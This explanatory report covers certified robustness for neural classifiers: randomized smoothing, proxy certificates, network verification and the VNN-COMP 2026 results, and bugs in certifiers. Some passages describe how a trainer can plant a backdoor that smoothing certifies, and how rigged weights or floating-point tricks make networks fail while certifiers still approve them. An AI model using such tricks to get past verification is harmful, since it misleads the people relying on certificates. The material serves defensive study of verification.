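The certificate applies to *g*, not to Snoogle's original classifier *f*, which may still fail on a tiny change to an input that the bank has certified. The bank therefore has to use the vote for its decisions. Voting takes fewer queries than certifying. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an input almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

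A certificate also shows only that the label is stable, so a classifier that approves every application would get the largest radius the query budget allows. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that such a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average certified radius, a common measure of progress. They also found that training methods that raised this average made models less robust on hard examples. Certified accuracy is a better measure because it requires a correct label at a fixed radius.

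Smoothing can remove a backdoor that works only at isolated points. However, *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that a trainer can corrupt a whole ball around a chosen input. Most noisy copies of that input then receive the wrong answer, and the certifier may report a large radius for that answer.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed *p*, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so *p* falls and the vote is wrong more often. At σ = 0 the smoothed model is the original one, and as σ grows without limit it gives the same answer to every input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with one model and 10,000 queries per image. The entries are certified accuracies in per cent.

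| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros occur because 10,000 queries can certify a radius of at most about 0.8 at σ = 0.25 or 1.6 at σ = 0.5, however stable the model is.

The best noise level varies by image, but choosing it separately for each image leaves a gap in the proof, because an attacker might change the chosen noise level instead of the vote. Sun, Mao and Vechev proved that the certificate still holds if the noise level is constant across the certified region. They use one smoothed model to choose the level and a second to classify the image, certify both, and keep the smaller radius. This takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking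 language.

Although the theorem holds for any *f*, an ordinary classifier gives poor certificates because it wasn't trained on such noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. A bank that can't retrain Snoogle's model can put a denoiser in front of it, a second model that removes noise from the image before classification. The theorem then applies to the denoiser and classifier together as *f*. For images, researchers commonly use diffusion models as denoisers, since these learn to generate pictures by removing noise.

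### Results and their cost

Many of the best recent results rely on denoising before classification, which slows each query. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed one such method at more than 52 minutes per image. They trained a single network to give consistent answers across noise levels, so that each noisy copy needs only one pass. With 10,000 copies, a smaller version takes six seconds per image on one graphics processor. A larger version with 100,000 copies takes 1 minute 41 seconds.

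Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model and addressed its errors. When the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly, it produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The team searched for noise that caused especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

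These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Method | Queries per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 10,000 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per image | 10,000 for each certificate | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

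The figures in the fourth row are the highest, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Cohen et al. and Lei et al. each used 500 images. In every row except the last, the noise level varies with the radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in the row. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia et al. certified 62.8% and Lei et al. 61.4%, compared with 45.3% for Sun, Mao and Vechev.

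To estimate robust risk to within one percentage point, the bank would have to certify 18,445 examples. On one processor, that takes about 31 hours at six seconds each, or about three weeks at 1 minute 41 seconds each. These running times are more practical for an audit than for a service that has to certify each decision as it makes it.

Some researchers have therefore tried to replace most of the queries. Lin and colleagues approximate the effect of the noise with a formula that treats most of the network as linear near the input. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the vote counts, so one pass through that model replaces thousands of queries. It then uses a held-out sample to make the predictions conservative.

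### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) speeds up certification by accepting a stated rate of false certificates. Its proxy certificate adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the bank would collect a few hundred unlabelled applications like those it expects to receive and run the full smoothing certificate on each. Those that pass can't become false approvals, leaving aside the small sampling error. The bank would then pick the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves those that fail.

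The bank sets the threshold on clean inputs, so it must choose a false approval rate low enough to allow for attacks. If the final rate can be at most 5%, the same Gaussian calculation as before gives a permitted rate during calibration of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − *r*/σ). For σ = 0.5, that is about 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.75 it is 0.08%, and 500 calibration examples are too few to establish a rate that low, so the basic method certifies nothing at that radius. A variant that uses up to 20,000 queries on each calibration example can certify robustness there.

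On ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the number of queries per image from 2,000 to 51, using 50 to determine the label and one to certify it. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. At radius 0.5 it fell more, from 47.6% to 28.0%. If the bank runs the full certificate whenever the proxy fails to certify an image, it recovers the lost coverage, but the average at radius 0.14 rises to 829 queries per image. The researchers also tested the method on a text classifier, with inserted words as the perturbation.

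The guarantee that takes less computation still covers worst-case perturbations, but it holds only on average over inputs. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will be altered so that their label changes and still be approved. That 5% is a share of all inputs, not of approvals, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be false. Those false approvals could all fall on one class or one group of applicants. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher, and one threshold reached 5.79% in testing.

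The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose which application to alter may look for the kind the proxy handles worst, and one who can resubmit an application gets a new draw of the noise each time. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxies to audit large datasets, to monitor models, and to decide when to run the full certificate. A bank that only wants to estimate robust risk across all its applicants could allow for false approvals by adding five percentage points to its upper bound. The proxy's approval cannot prove to an individual customer that their refusal was stable.

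## Certifying robustness from the weights: from ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP 2026

A bank that has the classifier's weights can calculate what the network does over a whole region of inputs at once, without noisy copies or voting. The certificate then covers Snoogle's original classifier and does not depend on random sampling. But the calculation can become enormous even for a small network.

### Ten properties of 45 networks

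The usual first test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs and five advisories. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

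These properties could be written down because each of the five inputs is a physical quantity: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. A range for each input describes a set of encounters, and an engineer can say which advice would be wrong in all of them. For example, the system should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. Because the system issues the advisory with the lowest output, this rule means that the "clear of conflict" output must not be the lowest anywhere in a certain five-dimensional box. The rule needs no labelled examples or data distribution, since the advice would be wrong however rarely the encounter occurs.

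Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### Why no fast method is known

The networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sign of every sum were fixed, the network would reduce to a single linear function, which would be easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations of signs, or about 10^90. Many of them can't occur, but no known method always finds the relevant ones quickly.

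There is good reason to doubt that such a method exists. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs, *c* + 2*v* hidden neurons and two outputs. The following encoding has those dimensions.

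1. Each input lies between 0 and 1 and stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.
2. For the clause "*p* or *q* or not *r*", one neuron computes ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms.

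A verifier can then check whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every formula of this kind, as well as the many scheduling and design problems that computer scientists can translate into such formulas. This makes network verification NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

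NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. The benchmark contains 100 formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every assignment for the largest would take about 10^30 steps, yet four tools solved all 100 instances with a limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how they do it:

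*f*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), for *x* between −1 and 1

The function *f* is 0 for negative *x*, rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that *f* never exceeds 1.2.

Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, passes ranges through the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2*x* − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so its ReLU also lies between 0 and 1. The largest value consistent with these ranges is 2·1 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the claim, because it combines ReLU(*x*) = 1, which requires *x* = 1, with ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0, which requires *x* to be at most 0.5.

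Linear relaxation avoids some of this by keeping track of *x*. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. For the other neuron the verifier needs a lower line, and any line α(2*x* − 1) with α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = 1/2, that gives

*f*(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1) − (*x* − 1/2) = 1.5

The two occurrences of *x* cancel. With slope α = 0 the bound would be 2, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it would be 3. No slope gives a bound below 1.5, so the claim remains undecided.

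Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Split at *x* = 0, where the first neuron changes sign. If *x* is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and so does *f*. If *x* is at least 0, ReLU(*x*) is exactly *x*, and ReLU(2*x* − 1) is at least 2*x* − 1, so

*f*(*x*) ≤ 2*x* − (2*x* − 1) = 1

This is the true maximum, and it proves the claim. The second neuron can still have either sign in the right half, but the verifier doesn't have to split on it. Branch and bound saves time over listing all sign patterns because it stops as soon as the bounds are good enough.

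Interval arithmetic could also prove the claim by splitting the input range, but it would need five pieces, one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1. With five inputs, each split into five, there would be 3,125 pieces.

To prove local robustness, a verifier bounds the margin, which is the output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other label. If the margin stays positive throughout *U*(*x*), the predicted label can't change.

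In a deep network, bound propagation carries such lines from layer to layer, and the verifier tunes thousands of slopes by gradient steps. Splitting is also less simple than in the example. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying control systems, explains that fixing the sign of a hidden neuron may not tighten the bounds at all, because the basic calculation treats neurons independently and ignores the new constraint. A method called β-CROWN adds the constraint as a penalty with an adjustable weight β. The verifier accepts the claim once it has proved every subproblem, and rejects it if one yields a counterexample. Since the subproblems are independent, a graphics processor can bound many at once.

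### The 2026 competition

The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, takes its name from the slopes α and the weights β. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its main track and seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks and 13 tools.

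Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earns nothing. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, and the others score in proportion to their points. The maximum total score in 2026 was 2,400.

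The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the tool reporting the violation has to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they required this input to stay within the stated limits, with no tolerance. If the network's output fell short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't count the result against tools that had reported a proof.

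These are the results for the 3,373 instances in the main track:

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
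| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. SuperSimple shows how much of this depends on branch and bound. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a baseline that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

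The errors had different causes. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so its 955 failures are weak evidence about its reasoning. NeuralSAT lost third place because of 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on a text benchmark. It would have scored about 1,866 if those answers had earned zero points instead of penalties. α,β-CROWN made its one error on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It solved 59 of the benchmark's 60 instances but still scored below Vibecheck, which solved 53.

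The "proved" column needs more caution than the "refuted" one, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the tools don't have to submit their proofs. SobolBox samples the network without using its weights, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them count as proved. Under the scoring rules, guessing that a property holds gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 such guesses are right.

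ACT came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, where α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its claims may be false. False claims were unlikely to be caught in the competition, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

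### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the program under their direction. They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The tool combines several known techniques, including integer programming and bound propagation with tuned slopes. It also uses a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which they call "maybe new".

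Bak's group also entered nnenum, a tool that Bak first published several years earlier. It solved 1,378 instances, against 3,108 for Vibecheck, and gave 58 wrong or unsupported answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nnenum took part in about half of the benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. Still, Vibecheck, built by two people with an AI model, came within 3% of the score of the winning tool, which rests on years of published research. Vibecheck's having no detected errors is good evidence that its counterexamples are correct, but weaker evidence for its 1,947 proofs, because a false proof would go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample or the organisers already knew the answer.

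### What makes an instance hard

People often ask how large a network these tools can handle, but the competition results don't follow size very closely. Here is how α,β-CROWN did on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
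| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16, an image classifier for ImageNet, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some of these properties let a single pixel change and others let all 150,528 input values change, but the benchmark's description doesn't specify the size of the changes. The result therefore shows that a tool can propagate bounds through a network with 138 million parameters, but not that VGG-16 is robust to changes of any particular size.

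Eighteen instances are also far too few to estimate robust risk. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance, so the 18,445 examples needed for a margin of one percentage point could take up to 256 days on one machine.

The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided. This is partly because this benchmark and the CIFAR-100 one exclude images that a basic linear relaxation could verify. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU is.

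The number of inputs mainly affects what a verifier splits. With two or five inputs, it can cut the input region into small boxes, as in the two-neuron example. Halving each of 3,072 inputs once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so for images the tools split on the signs of neurons instead. A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make verification hard. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks whose first layers map the entire perturbation set to a single point, so the output is constant over that set regardless of the number of inputs or what the later layers compute.

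Larger perturbations make verification harder because they leave more neurons undecided. If *x* in the two-neuron example ranges only from 0.6 to 1, both sums are always positive, and bound propagation gives exactly 1 without any splitting. On the full range from −1 to 1, each sum can be positive or negative. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* measured how the perturbation radius affects the running time of a search that repeatedly calls a verifier to find a small part of a network that provably preserves the network's behaviour. On networks for handwritten digits, running times were almost the same for small radii but rose clearly for larger ones.

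Differences in training between networks can outweigh the effect of a larger radius. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of test images for one network at a radius of 2/255, but on only 1.3% at 8/255 for a network of the same design trained for that radius.

Undecided neurons are the most direct cause of the difficulty, and one benchmark isolates them quite well. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. For instance, if a sum *z* is always positive, the network can compute it as

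*z* = *k* + ReLU(*z* − *k*) − ReLU(*k* − *z*)

where *k* is a number in the middle of the range of *z*. Nothing has changed for the user, but the verifier now faces two neurons that can each be on or off. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances in this benchmark. PyRAT solved 94 and NNV 57, although the rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit.

Some undecided neurons loosen the bounds much more than others, so counting them is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Troxell and colleagues use pairs of neurons that receive the same sum *s* with different constants added. The difference ReLU(*s* + 0.2) − ReLU(*s*), for example, can never be negative, but a relaxation that treats the two neurons separately, with *s* between −1 and 1, can only show that it is at least −0.4. Over hundreds of pairs, these errors can add up to more than the margin, even though a person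 could write the proof in one line.

A claim is also harder to prove when it has little slack. In the two-neuron example, linear relaxation alone proves that *f* stays below 1.6, but proving that it stays below 1.2 requires a split. Troxell and colleagues produce hard instances by calculating the exact distance at which a small network's label first changes and then asking for a proof at a slightly smaller distance. A bank can't avoid such cases by choosing a convenient radius, because some applicants will always be close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

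### Properties other than pixel noise

Letting each pixel change independently is easy to specify but poorly describes what usually happens to a camera or its surroundings. Several of the benchmarks use perturbations closer to those in real use.

In the distribution-shift benchmark, the shift is a shear, which slants a handwritten digit. A generative network learned from examples how shearing alters an image. The verifier treats this network and the classifier as a single network, keeps the original digit fixed, and lets the numbers that describe the shear vary within a small ball. Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover every image the generative network can produce from that ball, but experiments are needed to check whether those images resemble real slanted handwriting. To apply the method to a recession, the bank would first need a trustworthy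 model of how a recession changes loan applications.

MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. Its designers calculated the range of each pixel over the whole movement, which reduces the problem to an ordinary one about pixel ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so a robot would leave the certified region almost immediately.

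Control systems are more like ACAS Xu, since engineers can derive the property from physics. One benchmark concerns a neural network that steers a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Engineers can prove that the drone settles into its target position by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the drone gets there. A second network supplies the candidate function, and the verifier has to show that this function falls everywhere in a given region. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT and NNV found some of the counterexamples but no proofs, although the problem has only six inputs and 275 parameters.

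The 68 proofs cover every state in their regions. But they apply to a simulated drone, because the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A claim about a real drone would also need a bound on the network's approximation error.

Some properties, such as global robustness, compare two runs of the same network. Unlike local robustness, global robustness is a claim about any two nearby inputs. Every useful classifier changes its predicted class somewhere, so the claim has to exempt inputs near a decision boundary or limit the change in the network's numerical outputs instead. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that relaxations alone tend to raise false alarms on these problems. Their branch-and-bound tool solved more of 817 test problems than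 the methods they compared it with.

The bank might want to know whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a refusal. A verifier can check this by running two copies of the classifier on applications that differ only in income. Until 2026 the competition's format could not express properties that involve several runs of a network. The new version can, and one of the first benchmarks to use it tested 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

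## When certificates are wrong: bugs, rounding and secret models

α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 proofs in the 2026 competition, and anyone who relies on one of them also relies on the program that reported it. Verifiers are software and have bugs. They also usually reason about an idealised network that computes with real numbers, while the bank would run one that rounds.

### Three faults in a simple certifier

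In 2021 Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a certifier much simpler than the competition tools. It relies on a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the input moves. If the winning score at *x* leads a rival's by *m*, the certifier accepts a radius ε when

*m* > *L*·ε

With a lead of 1.2 and *L* = 2, for example, every radius below 0.6 passes. The bank would calculate *L* once, and then each application would take only a few multiplications.

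Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the published program certify fragile outputs. The simplest is to make the scores tie. The program added *L*·ε to each rival's score and checked whether any result exceeded the winner's score. It excluded the winner from this comparison by discarding every score equal to the winner's. When all scores were equal, it therefore discarded the rivals too and certified the output at any radius, even though the smallest change can alter the label when scores tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives all-zero scores, and the researchers found such inputs for three image classifiers.

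The program also calculated *L* incorrectly. It repeatedly multiplied a vector by a layer's weights and rescaled it to length 1, adding 10⁻⁹ to the length each time to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ was larger than the length, so *L* came out far too low. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely affects the true *L*. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them certified.

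The third fault came from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated *L* as exactly zero, and every output passed at every radius.

Even without these faults, the method would have been unsafe, because it approaches the true value of *L* from below. An underestimate is good enough for training a network, but a certifier needs an estimate that is never too low.

### What the Dafny proof covers

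Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the guarantee for every permitted input.

Their program uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, then multiplies these bounds together. The first estimate is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never below the true factor. For a layer that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, this gives √13, or about 3.61, while the true factor is 3. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares both stretch factors, so repeating the calculation on the product and taking a square root gives a tighter bound of 3.14. Another round gives 3.01. The program can stop after any round and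 still have a valid upper bound.

The proof covers the code that calculates *L* and the code that certifies each output. It shows that if the program certifies an output, no input within the stated distance receives a different label. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, and anyone relying on it must also trust Dafny and its compiler. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that many networks add to their weighted sums. It also assumes the network computes with real numbers.

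| Images | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Radius | Time to calculate *L* | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% |

After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below what the unverified program reported for the same networks. The restriction to simple networks lowered it much more. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius for a more advanced network. The radii are also small, since 0.3 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit changes each pixel by less than three grey levels.

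### Real numbers and floating point

Computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven, so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A proof about real numbers does not directly apply to a program that rounds this way.

Such small errors can make the Dafny certifier issue false certificates, even though its *L* is usually higher than necessary. Murray (2026) showed this on the same three networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Starting from test images, Murray searched close to the decision boundary for pairs of inputs that refute a certificate, and stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. The certified radii were at most about two millionths, too small to matter to an attacker. A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates at the radii in the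 table.

Murray then rigged the networks. The digit classifier got a bias of one million on every neuron in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two cancel almost exactly, and biases don't affect *L*. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the signal's detail before the output layer cancels the bias. The rigged classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same trick produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

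The Dafny proof excludes networks with biases, but extending it to them would not have prevented these errors, because the certificates are already correct for real arithmetic. A bank could reasonably ignore errors of this size if it trained the network itself, but it has more reason to worry if Snoogle chose the weights.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, so that the winning score exceeds the rival's by *L*·ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it still takes milliseconds per input. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs, but the certifier used in the tests is a separate Python program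 without such a proof.

### The same weights on another machine

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, adding 512 ones, then adding 2⁵³ and subtracting it again, gives 512. If 2⁵³ is added before the ones instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Software libraries and graphics processors order additions for speed, and that order can change with the hardware or the number of inputs in a batch.

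In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums as hidden switches in a digit classifier. On a graphics processor, one network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time. Another network's accuracy switched between the same two figures depending on whether the computer used single or double precision.

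They then ran eight verifiers, among them β-CROWN, on 100 images. Every verifier detected the switch in the batch-size example, because its bounds happened to include both results. All eight missed the precision switch and a switch based on the sum of 512 ones, though the latter never fired in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried. The verifiers had bounded the real-number result, or the result of one order of additions, rather than the result that the deployed network computed.

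A certificate should name the number format, library, hardware and batch size, and the bank should certify again if any of these changes. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to need strong assumptions of this kind. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, which represents numbers as scaled integers. Integer sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow.

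The competition organisers faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a fixed tolerance on the constraints, which can cause a true claim to be judged false. Take the two-neuron function *f*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) and the claim that *f* never exceeds 0.9 for *x* up to 0.45. The claim is true, since *f*(0.45) is exactly 0.9. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit *x* = 0.4501 as a counterexample, where *f* is 0.9002. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could then both count as correct.

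That is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs and only a small one on outputs, to allow for slight differences between a tool's arithmetic and the organisers'. The organisers ran every submitted input in one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds. The rules make borderline results reproducible, but they don't settle which answer is right for a different computer.

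### Proofs that a small program can check

Proving α,β-CROWN correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their Lipschitz certifier, would be an enormous job. They estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, and their certifier is tiny compared with α,β-CROWN. A more practical approach is for the large tool to output a proof of each result, which a small program that is easier to prove correct can then check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published a method for generating and checking such proofs for neural networks in 2025.

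For the earlier claim that the two-neuron function never exceeds 1.2, such a proof could list the split at *x* = 0, a bound for each neuron on each half, and the multipliers that combine those bounds. The checker confirms that the halves cover the whole range and that each bound holds on its half, then combines the bounds and compares the result with 1.2. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the split and the multipliers, so a bug in the search can waste time or lead to a proof that fails, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false claim. SobolBox reports that a property holds after sampling the network, so it would have no such proof to submit.

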